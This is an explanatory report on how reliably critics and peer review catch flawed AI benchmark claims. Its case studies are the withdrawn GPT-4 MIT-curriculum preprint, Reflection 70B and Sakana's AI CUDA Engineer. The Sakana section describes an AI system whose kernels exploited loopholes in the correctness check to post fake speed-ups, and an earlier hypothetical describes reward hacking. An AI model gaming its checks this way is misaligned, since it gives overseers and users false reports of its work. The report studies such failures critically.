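# How reliably outside critics catch flawed AI evaluation claims

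## What outside scrutiny and formal review do, and how to measure whether they work

Companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them and publish the results. They typically report a score, such as the share of exam questions a system answered correctly, and compare it with the scores of rival systems. An evaluation claim is a public statement that an AI system achieved a given result on a given test. Buyers use these claims to choose products, researchers build on them, and officials use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

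Referees for journals and conferences catch some errors in AI evaluation claims before publication, and bloggers, independent researchers and rival companies catch others afterwards, sometimes within days. It is hard to say how often either group succeeds, because errors that everyone misses can't be counted.

### The parts of an evaluation claim

In a hypothetical example, a company announces that its model, Larch, scored 90% on a test called ChemTest, ten points above the nearest rival, and therefore reasons about chemistry as well as a graduate student. The announcement has six parts, and any one can be wrong even if the other five are correct.

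| Part | What it is | An invented error |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI system that took the test | The company tested an internal version of Larch and sells a weaker one |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems | Sixty of ChemTest's 500 questions appear word for word in Larch's training data |
| Answer key | The reference answers or tests against which someone marks the output | The key has the wrong boiling point for a compound, so a correct answer loses the mark |
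| Evaluation harness | The code and settings that run the model on the benchmark and score it | A bug in the scoring code counts blank answers as correct |
| Comparison | The other scores beside which the company sets its own | Larch had ten attempts at each question and the rival had one |
| Interpretation | What the company concludes from the score | ChemTest consists of facts to recall, and the company concludes that Larch can reason |

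Some of these errors have names. Contamination means that a model's training data or prompt contained test questions or answers. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task. Larch would be an example if it had learned in training to leave hard questions blank because blanks earned marks. The error in the last row is a failure of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

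*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the subject more formally into a model, evaluation data, a metric and a decision rule that turns scores into a verdict. The more theoretical the conclusion, the more conditions have to hold, so "Larch reasons like a graduate student" requires many more than "Larch got 450 of these 500 questions right." Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of an ability has already assumed some theory of that ability. Validity is therefore a property of a proposed interpretation and use, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), and the same benchmark can support one conclusion but not another.

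This affects what to count as an error. A critic with access can usually settle whether an answer key is wrong or the scoring has a bug, because these are questions of fact, but whether ChemTest measures reasoning may stay open for years. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), similarly says that journals should correct errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time, and leave matters of debate to letters and new papers.

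Small faults in the middle rows can change which model ranks first. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) collects examples, including studies in which changing the prompt's format reordered the models, and one in which correcting the errors in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, also reordered them.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both the comparison of its benchmark scores with an earlier model's and the interpretation of those scores were disputed. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, put Astra's best score at 62.7% with the standard harness, the same minimal interface for every model. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning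 between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores were correct, but news outlets wrongly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The technology site TNW conceded in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the mismatched pair itself, and gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump. OpenAI had spoken of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, while ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

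The developer can also complain about the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low scores to the official harness, which did not retain the model's reasoning.

### Who checks which claims

In formal review, a journal or conference organises the checking, usually before publication. Informal scrutiny is done by people whom no journal, conference or developer appointed. They publish on blogs, forums, social media and code sites, or as preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for referees). Post-publication critique is any published criticism of a finished work, including journal letters and blog posts.

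Referees review only what authors submit, and a company with a product to launch has little reason to submit anything. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a refereed paper on R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was apparently the first major large language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, the team added detail about the training data and safety, and toned down language that described the model in human terms. But DeepSeek had released R1 in January, and users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face by the time the refereed paper came out.

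Informal critics can challenge any public claim as soon as it appears, even if it has passed peer review. Nobody vets these critics, and they choose their own targets. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, complain that the outcome of disputes on social media can depend on how many followers an author has. They add that researchers can dismiss a blog post criticizing their flawed paper because only the paper passed peer review.

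A large share of what companies claim about their models now reaches only these informal critics. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, write that the main way to establish what models can do has largely moved from peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blog posts. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 major builders during 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most frequent, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Builders also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves.

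The counts describe the announcements well, but they cannot show that refereed results once mattered more, because they cover only one year and the study deliberately excluded research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany a release). The premise is still plausible, and it has a little independent support from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs whose public leaderboards link to descriptions of the systems on them. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) sorted the entries by type of document. On the Verified leaderboard, 40 entries had a scientific article or preprint and 38 had a blog post; on the Lite leaderboard, 39 had an article or preprint and 18 had a blog post. Since the article counts include preprints, the number that referees had reviewed was probably lower.

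For a critic, the fragmentation of benchmarks may matter more than the venue. Few people seem likely to volunteer to audit a benchmark that only one company uses, because they would be checking only that company's claim, whereas a fault in AIME 2025 affects dozens of announcements.

### Five stages between an error and its correction

Five things have to happen before an error in a published claim is out of circulation, and the process can stop at any of them.

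1. Outsiders can inspect the claim. They need to know which model ran, on which questions and with what settings. Ideally they also have item-level results, meaning the model's recorded answer and mark for each question, as opposed to one total score. On an internal OpenAI test of how often Astra makes things up, two Stanford researchers could not find even the number of questions, TNW reported. Fuller paperwork would not remove every obstacle. A company that serves a model over a closed interface can change which version a name refers to, and *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) concedes that outsiders cannot resolve this.

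2. Someone finds the error. Access does not guarantee it. The same audit of disclosure notes that a paper could get full marks for openness and still have used a contaminated training set or the wrong baseline.

3. The finder tells whoever is responsible. Many finders don't. Molckovsky, Vickers and Tang (2011), in *Characterization of Published Errors in High-Impact Oncology Journals*, surveyed Canadian oncologists: 59% had noticed errors in cancer publications, and only 13% had reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues have a case from machine learning, in which a researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival. The researcher said that the field would not value a paper about this, and never documented the finding outside Twitter.

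4. The responsible party changes the record. ICMJE asks journals for a notice that details the changes, and for a new version of the article with the dates on which the editors made them. Company posts have no such rule. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported in the magazine *Fortune* that OpenAI had altered benchmark figures in its launch post after publication. Archived copies showed five changed metrics. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%. Some of the edits may have been honest corrections, and two of them raised a competitor's scores. Without a dated notice, a reader has no way to tell a correction from a touch-up.

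5. Readers change what they rely on. A third of the oncologists did not read errata. Corrections still had an effect in that field: 15% of citations repeated a serious error before the erratum appeared, and 2% did so afterwards. The evidence for AI is thinner. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a critique of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came later than that. Steady use would have put roughly half of them there, so the figure fits builders who carried on as before.

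### The rates, with a worked example

Four measures cover different stages of this process. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that someone finds. Precision is the share of alleged errors that turn out to be real, so it measures the critics' accuracy. The correction rate is the share of reported errors that lead to a correction, retraction or similar notice. Uptake is the degree to which later readers and authors stop relying on a refuted claim.

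The rates can differ widely for the same set of events. Suppose developers publish 100 flawed claims in a year. Critics examine 50 of these, find the flaw in 30, and report all 30. The developers correct 9.

- Correction rate among reported errors: 9 / 30 = 30%
- Share of all errors that end in a correction: 9 / 100 = 9%

The 9% is the product of three rates: 50/100 (flawed claims that were examined) × 30/50 (examined claims whose flaws were found) × 9/30 (reported flaws that were corrected). The detection rate, 30/100, equals the correction rate, 9/30, but it measures the share of all flawed claims whose flaws were found.

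Suppose critics examine 50 of 100 flawed claims and find errors in 30, and developers correct 9 of those. The system's success rate is then 30% measured against complaints, but 9% measured against all flawed claims. These figures also give an idea of where more effort would help. If developers corrected every error reported to them, 70 of the 100 flawed claims would still stand. If critics instead examined all 100 claims with the same skill and developers stayed just as reluctant, critics would find 60 errors and developers would correct 18.

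Precision can't be calculated from these numbers because it also depends on how often critics allege errors in sound claims, and all 100 claims here are flawed. If the critics also alleged errors in 10 sound claims, they made 40 allegations, 30 of them right, and their precision was 75%. Anyone measuring a correction rate in practice also needs to know the precision. Studies often count complaints without knowing which were justified, so a low correction rate can mean either that developers refused to fix real errors or that many complaints were wrong.

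### Why famous cases cannot settle the question

Suppose 4 of the 9 corrections made the news. A reader who collects well-known cases will find 4 serious errors, each correctly identified by a critic and then corrected, which is a perfect record. The record would look the same if developers had published 1,000 flawed claims that year and corrected only those 9. The reader heard about these cases because they ended in a correction, so the reader can't use them to estimate how often errors are corrected.

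Famous cases still show what outside critics can do. In 2023, outsiders took only days to discredit the claim that GPT-4 could master MIT's mathematics and computing curriculum. But famous claims tend to have many readers and often come with material that anyone can download. Both make it more likely that someone will find a flaw, so critics probably catch flaws in obscure claims less often.

Collections of published corrections have a milder version of the same defect. *Correction notices in psychology* raises the possibility that corrections of errors serious enough to change a paper's conclusions go unpublished, because journals discourage such notices or because authors fear the stigma. Very few of the notices in that study thanked an outsider for finding the error, perhaps because outsiders seldom find errors or because journals seldom mention it when they do. These collections also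 can't show how many errors were reported but never fixed. *Appraising Important Medical Literature Biases* admits that, personal experience aside, its authors do not know how many errors readers detect and publishers knowingly leave in place.

In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), Ioannidis argued that science does not always correct itself by default. In *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?* (2021), Vazire and Holcombe proposed indicators of whether a given field does, beginning with transparency, that an outsider can verify. These indicators show that correction could happen, but measuring how often errors are caught or corrected requires a list of cases drawn up before their outcomes are known. To measure detection, researchers can plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many the referees notice, or rerun a random sample of published results.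 To measure correction, they can follow every complaint on file, including those that never became public, as the biologist Paul Brookes did in 2014. Machine learning has little evidence of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues say they drew on anecdotes and personal experience for parts of their argument because peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques is scarce.

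## GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum: a claim withdrawn in nine days

On 15 June 2023 Iddo Drori, a computer scientist at Boston University, posted a paper on the preprint server arXiv. He had 14 co-authors, several of them professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, had solved every question in a test made up of MIT coursework. (EECS is electrical engineering and computer science.)

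Nine days later Drori withdrew the paper. By then three MIT students had publicly criticized the result in detail, and three of the co-authors had disowned it. Informal scrutiny is rarely much faster, and the students were right about the main faults. But the co-authors say Drori already knew of problems when he posted the paper, and the official reason for the withdrawal was unrelated to the score.

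### How GPT-4 got to 100%

The authors collected 4,550 questions, with solutions, from the problem sets, midterms and final exams of 30 courses. They picked 288 at random as a test set, leaving out questions that relied on images.

GPT-4 got many chances at each question. A Chinese technology site reprinted the script that ran the test, along with most of the students' findings, in 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023) ("GPT-4's perfect MIT score questioned"). The script worked like this:

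1. It chose three experts for GPT-4 to play, one after another.
2. As the first expert, GPT-4 answered the question without any examples, which researchers call a zero-shot attempt.
3. A fresh call to GPT-4 compared the answer with the official solution and marked it.
4. If the marker rejected the answer, GPT-4 tried again with three worked examples in its prompt (a few-shot attempt). These were the three questions in the dataset that most resembled the test question, each with its solution. To find them, the authors used software that turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are.
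5. If that failed too, GPT-4 got the same examples and an instruction to reason step by step.
6. If it was still wrong, GPT-4 criticised its own answer and rewrote it, up to two times.
7. The script then went through the same routine with the next expert.

Every new answer went back to the marker, so GPT-4 could hand in up to five answers per expert, or 15 per question. Zhang and colleagues reported the results as a ladder:

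| What GPT-4 had to work with | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| Worked examples as well | 93% |
| Step-by-step reasoning as well | 95% |
| Self-criticism as well | 97% |
| Expert roles as well | 100% |

The script tried the extra methods only after the marker had rejected an answer, and one accepted answer was enough to count a question as solved. Adding a method could therefore raise the score but never lower it, so the results would look like a comparison in which each addition helps even if the added methods were no better than trying again.

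Drori (2023) defended this kind of help in slides from February 2023, arguing that a language model should have at least the learning methods available to humans, including earlier examples and several attempts. That is reasonable for homework, where a student can look up a similar problem and ask a tutor what went wrong. It doesn't fit the claim that GPT-4 had aced the curriculum, because students taking an exam can't have their answers marked and keep trying until they are right.

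### What the students found

Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, who were about to start their final year in EECS at MIT, came across the paper on the morning of Friday 16 June, when it was already going viral on Twitter. By their account, they doubted the method within an hour and the dataset within two. Chowdhuri posted a link to their critique on 17 June.

Outside critics read the 288 questions and found at least ten that nobody could answer from the information given. One was described as a variation on "problem 2" but didn't include problem 2. Another required access to a live computer terminal, and another was a statement with no question. With ten unanswerable questions, an honest test-taker could get at most 278 out of 288, or 96.5%, so GPT-4's perfect score was itself evidence that something had gone wrong.

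The worked examples in GPT-4's prompts explained part of its score. Fourteen of the 288 questions were duplicates, identical or a few characters apart, and a search for the most similar question will return a duplicate if there is one. The test was then contaminated, because GPT-4's prompt contained the question and its solution. To measure how common this was, the students wrote a short program that found the longest run of text shared by each test question and its examples, and divided its length by that of the shorter text. Many questions scored very high. The measure overstates the leak somewhat, since two parts of one problem can share a long introduction and still have different answers, but some of the examples matched the test question word for word.

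The retries were a subtler leak. The script never showed GPT-4 the official solution at this stage, but it used the solution to decide whether GPT-4 should try again. About 16% of the test, or some 46 questions, was multiple choice. Suppose each had four options and a program guessed blindly. With one attempt it would get 11 or 12 right. With 15 independent attempts, its chance of hitting the right option at least once is

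1 − 0.75^15 ≈ 98.7%,

and it would get about 45 of the 46. (The students spoke of unlimited attempts, which is a slight exaggeration, but 15 is plenty.)

Retries also compound marking errors. If the marker wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a question that GPT-4 always gets wrong still has a 79% chance of being marked "solved" within 15 attempts. This could be how some of the unanswerable questions were marked as solved.

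GPT-4 graded its own answers, which was itself a reason to doubt the grading, since a model that misunderstands a question may well approve an answer with the same misunderstanding. An appendix to the preprint also lists GPT-4's zero-shot score on questions with images as 79%, at a time when ordinary users could send GPT-4 only text. Perhaps many of those questions made sense without the picture, but the score is still strange, and anyone reading the paper could have noticed it without checking the code.

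One of the bugs probably lowered GPT-4's score. The function for zero-shot attempts took the expert's role first and the question second, but the script supplied them in reverse. The prompt therefore gave GPT-4 the question as its role and an expert's name as the question to answer. This also meant that the authors had not run the experiment they described.

### The partial re-marking

The students then reran the zero-shot test and had people mark the answers. When 96 of the 288 answers had been marked, about 58% of those were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or invalid.

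The re-marked answers are best compared with the 90% the preprint reported when GPT-4 was given only the question, because they involved no examples or retries. For the same reason, the re-marking can't show how much the leaks added to the score. Even if every doubtful answer counts as correct, the total is about 68%, some 22 points below the reported figure. If the 96 answers were a random sample of the test, chance could shift that total by roughly eight points either way.

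Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that they could not vouch for every mark behind this figure until they had finished and double-checked the marking. They had done some of it themselves and left some to volunteers with PhD-level expertise who got in touch after the first post. They let anyone comment on the spreadsheet. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers*, an article in an Indian technology magazine, gives an earlier figure of 62.5%.

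A larger study suggests that the students' number was in the right range. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), from the Swiss university EPFL, tested GPT-4 on questions from the university's own courses. GPT-4 answered 65.8% correctly when the researchers took a majority vote over eight ways of prompting it, a method that needs no answer key. EPFL's announcement, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), leads with "up to 85%", which counts a question as answered if any of the eight prompts produced the right answer. The gap of almost 20 points gives an idea of how much the score rises when someone with the answer key picks the best attempt.

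In the same study, GPT-4's marks were on average only about 2.75% higher than those of human markers. This suggests that GPT-4 can mark fairly well with a well-designed procedure, so lenient marking may not explain the whole drop from 90% to 58% at MIT. The students were also working from a new run of the model, and human markers may have been stricter about incomplete answers.

### The statement and the withdrawal

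On 24 June three of the co-authors, MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement. In the passage quoted by Wccftech (2023), a technology news site, they say that many of the co-authors had not agreed to the paper being posted, and that Drori went ahead "despite having been told of problems that should be corrected before publication". In iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article, Solar-Lezama adds that Drori had assured him that the MIT instructors had given permission for the use of their course materials, but they had not.

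If the statement is accurate, someone inside the project had found problems before any outsider saw the paper. The quoted passage doesn't identify the problems, so they may or may not have been the ones the students found. The preprint went out despite the internal warning, then was withdrawn within about a week of the public critique. The critics may have contributed as much by making the faults impossible to ignore as by discovering them.

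Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The comment on the arXiv listing gives only one reason, that the authors had no permission to release the questions or the model they had trained on them. It doesn't mention leaked answers, retries or unanswerable questions. It isn't clear that the authors would have withdrawn anything if the instructors had all given permission. Someone who classified corrections by their stated reasons would count this one as a data-rights problem and miss one of the best-known evaluation errors of 2023.

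### Why it went so quickly

Because the test set and the code were available, the students could read every question and trace how the script used the answers. Without those files, they would have had little more than a suspicion that 100% was too good to be true. The same claim had been around for months without the files. In slides from January 2023, Drori (2023) listed a manuscript called "Automatically graduating from MIT Mathematics and EECS at a human level" as under review, and his February slides said that the team's methods solved the entire curriculum. Outsiders had nothing to rerun, and the claim apparently went unchallenged until June.

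The authors had no permission to release the material that made the check possible. If they had respected the instructors' rights and kept the questions private, the students would have had a much harder time checking the paper, and it might have stayed up longer.

The critics also happened to be well placed to find the flaws. As EECS students at MIT, they knew what a complete problem from these courses looks like and could spot, for instance, that one question depended on a network address that only MIT had. Experts then offered to help them with the marking.

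The paper attracted critics because it was famous, with more than 500 retweets in a day. But the same attention spread its claim. On 17 June, as the critique was going up, Asecuritysite's *GPT-4 Is The Perfect Student* (2023) warned educators that unless they changed their assessments they would "get perfect answers every time". According to 新智元, a former Google Brain researcher complained that knowledgeable machine-learning people had hyped the result without expressing doubt, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared a comment praising public volunteer review. Both had a point, since many experts had passed the paper on, and only three students were needed to read the data.

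The perfect score made the flaws easier to catch. Ten of the test questions were unanswerable, which contradicts a score of 100% but would not have contradicted 92%. A paper claiming the lower score, with the same leaks and retries, might not have attracted as many readers or as much suspicion.

The withdrawal probably owed less to the detection of flaws than to the co-authors, who had reputations to protect and colleagues whose course materials were now online. A later MIT preprint shows what can happen without such co-authors. In November 2024 a student there posted a study of AI's effect on scientific discovery. It made a claim about productivity and involved no benchmark, but it too became influential before any referee had approved it. MIT disowned it in May 2025, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data. Even then the paper stayed up,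 because arXiv lets only authors withdraw their work and, as The Decoder reported, this author had not done so. MIT had to ask arXiv to step in.

Formal review played little part in this case, though the preprint had a peer-reviewed predecessor. In 2022 Drori and others published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on a program that solved university mathematics problems "at human level". The iSchools summary describes that paper's claims as similarly exaggerated. This single secondhand judgement is too little to support a comparison between referees and volunteers, but it does show that the earlier paper was disputed despite passing peer review.

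### What became of the claim

It is unclear how many later papers still cite the result. The arXiv listing carries a withdrawal notice and the final version has no PDF, but the abstract, with its "perfect solve rate", is still available. A copy of the paper's page from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and papers, has an AI-generated summary that credits GPT-4 with "near-perfect performance" and does not mention the withdrawal.

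Whether GPT-4 could have passed these courses was never settled. The three professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students had said only that the paper failed to show that language models could pass, and this more careful claim holds up better. In the EPFL study, GPT-4 got at least half the questions right in every course of the computer science master's programme, and at least 70% right in half of those courses, so whether it would earn a degree depends on the pass mark.

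Newer models have since made the argument outdated. An MIT committee has concluded that AI can now produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*.

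## Reflection 70B and the AI CUDA Engineer: company claims that outsiders reran

The students who critiqued the MIT preprint had its questions and code. Companies often publish neither, but if a company releases the model or the programs its AI system wrote, outsiders can repeat the test and see whether they get the same result.

Outsiders reran the tests behind a startup's record scores for Reflection 70B in September 2024 and another company's speed claims for the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. Both times they got far worse results, and both companies apologised within five days. Famous cases like these can't show how often a rerun contradicts a company's claims. A comparison by the research group Epoch AI is better evidence on that. It covers one model from each of eight developers and found no large gaps between reported and rerun scores.

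### Reflection 70B

On Thursday 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of HyperWrite, a small New York startup, announced Reflection 70B on X as "the world's top open-source model". HyperWrite had made it by giving Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, extra training in checking and correcting its own answers. Shumer published a chart of very high benchmark scores and said that the company had checked for overlap with the test questions. He also put the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on Hugging Face, so anyone with enough hardware could run it.

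VentureBeat (2024), a technology news site that covered the launch, later explained that it had accepted Shumer's figures because it lacked the time and resources to run benchmarks itself, and because most developers had been honest so far.

On Saturday Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, posted its own result for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Reflection 70B scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied the same day that the upload to Hugging Face had gone wrong and that the version on the company's own servers was better.

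He then gave a few people access to that version through a private interface. Artificial Analysis tested it and reported on Sunday night that the performance was impressive, though still short of the original claims. But the testers could see only the answers, not which model produced them. According to VentureBeat, they also asked why the company had published a different version instead of the better one it let them test. New weights appeared on Hugging Face, but they performed much worse than the private interface, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Users also found signs that the interface was sometimes passing questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival model from Anthropic.

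Shumer apologised on Tuesday 10 September, saying that he "got ahead of" himself, but did not explain the discrepancy. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied running anyone else's model behind the interface, but admitted that he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. It had emerged by then that Shumer was an investor in Glaive, which he had not mentioned at the launch.

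### The post-mortem

About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which had mishandled responses from an outside service and so inflated some scores. VentureBeat printed the old and new figures:

| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Corrected in October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
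| HumanEval (short programs) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs who had spent a weekend trying to get the model to work, objected that at least four had changed. Both descriptions fit the table, depending on how large a difference counts as a change. HumanEval has 164 questions, so a two-point fall is only three questions, which rerunning the same model could easily produce. The fall on MATH is too large to explain this way.

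The bug cannot explain the low score that Artificial Analysis measured on the first weekend, because that score was on MMLU, where Chaudhary's corrected figure is a point higher than the original. So there seem to have been two separate faults. The evaluation code had inflated the mathematics scores, and the public weights were far worse than whatever Chaudhary had tested. The company's only explanation for the second fault was the botched upload, and Chaudhary conceded that nobody had checked before the launch whether people could download and run the model.

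Chaudhary also released new weights, the training data and the evaluation code, so others could check the October scores. They still couldn't check what had been running in September. One Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit Chaudhary's story. That is speculation, but no test of the October weights could rule it out.

Critics took two days to show that the public model did not match the claim. An admission that the scores could not be reproduced took five days, and corrected scores took a month. Shumer then conceded, as The Decoder quotes him, that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Outsiders still don't know whether this was fraud or carelessness, and they probably can't find out by running benchmarks.

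### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Few engineers can write fast kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, and most researchers rely on the ready-made operations in PyTorch, a free software library. On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said wrote kernels automatically and made common PyTorch operations run 10 to 100 times as fast.

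The system used language models to translate a PyTorch operation into CUDA and then improved the result by a kind of breeding:

1. The language models wrote several variants of the kernel.
2. The evaluation code ran each variant and compared its output with PyTorch's.
3. It timed the variants whose output matched.
4. The system showed some of the correct ones to the language models, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones.

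A procedure like this is very good at finding kernels that exploit mistakes in its own evaluation code. A kernel that passes the comparison without doing the work will be extremely fast, so it rises to the top of the list and serves as an example for the next round.

Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. A user on X tried one that was supposed to be 150 times as fast as PyTorch and measured it as three times slower, so the claim was off by a factor of about 450. By 24 February the company had admitted that its system had found a way around the correctness check "in a number of cases", along with other loopholes in the tasks. It apologised and promised a revised paper. Before the admission, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) had reported that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because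 kernels were reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Insiders therefore knew about one problem of this kind before publication, as with the MIT preprint, but they fixed only that loophole and missed others.

The headline speed-up was not typical even of the company's own results. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with the announcement, reports tests on 250 tasks from a benchmark called KernelBench. The new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of them, and the median speed-up on those was 1.52 times. Over all 250 tasks the median was 1.34. Speed-ups of 50 times or more came from a few operations, some of which may not have needed any cheating. One was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. A general-purpose routine does all the multiplications by zero. A kernel that skips them can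 be far faster, but any programmer who noticed the zeros could write one.

The company's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. According to a Nikkei Asia headline carried in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, he expected improvements "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, came out in September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. They acknowledged fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and built a stricter benchmark, on which their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of these kernels lost their advantage on inputs of a different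 size.

Nvidia engineers later used a language model to review Sakana's published kernels for 59 of the problems (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*). They looked at 450 candidates and accepted a kernel for 52 problems. The accepted kernels had an average speed-up (geometric mean) of 1.13 times. The engineers were presenting a competing system, so they had some interest in a low number, but they used Sakana's own timings and only removed the kernels that failed the review. None of these later figures is near 10, and all are at least roughly in line with Ha's estimate.

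The correction was quick and fairly thorough, but it is poorly recorded. Sakana replaced the original announcement with a page for the revised paper, which has a title, an abstract and a link but no notice that an earlier claim was wrong. Clark also garbled the correction in *Import AI 401*, a widely read newsletter. He headed the item "Sakana uses AI to make dramatically more efficient CUDA kernels" and mentioned the bogus results further down. He attributed the explanation to a Twitter user, though its wording matches the company's own statement.

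### Eight developers on one benchmark

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Nearly every large developer publishes a score on it. Epoch AI took the best model from each of eight developers, among those it had tested itself, and set the published score beside its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
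|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. It would have called a difference significant if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. The largest result was 1.0. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

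This is convincing evidence against gross inflation. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test flags a published score only if it is off by at least about 5.3 points. It would catch a developer that had added 10 points to its true score about 96% of the time, and it would probably have caught Reflection 70B's nine-point drop on MATH too. But it would catch an addition of 3 points only about 20% of the time, so eight passes in a row would be no surprise even if every developer added a point or two.

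Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. This is only weak evidence that published scores tend to be higher, because six or more would be higher about 14% of the time if each were equally likely to land above or below Epoch's. On average, the eight published scores are 0.7 points higher, with a 95% range of roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that figure, six of seven scores are higher and the average difference is +1.1 points, but the 95% range still includes zero.

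Developers could report slightly inflated scores without being dishonest. They know which settings suit their own models, and if they run a test several times, they may well publish one of the better results. Even a small bias could still mislead buyers, because the published scores of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within 1.8 points of one another.

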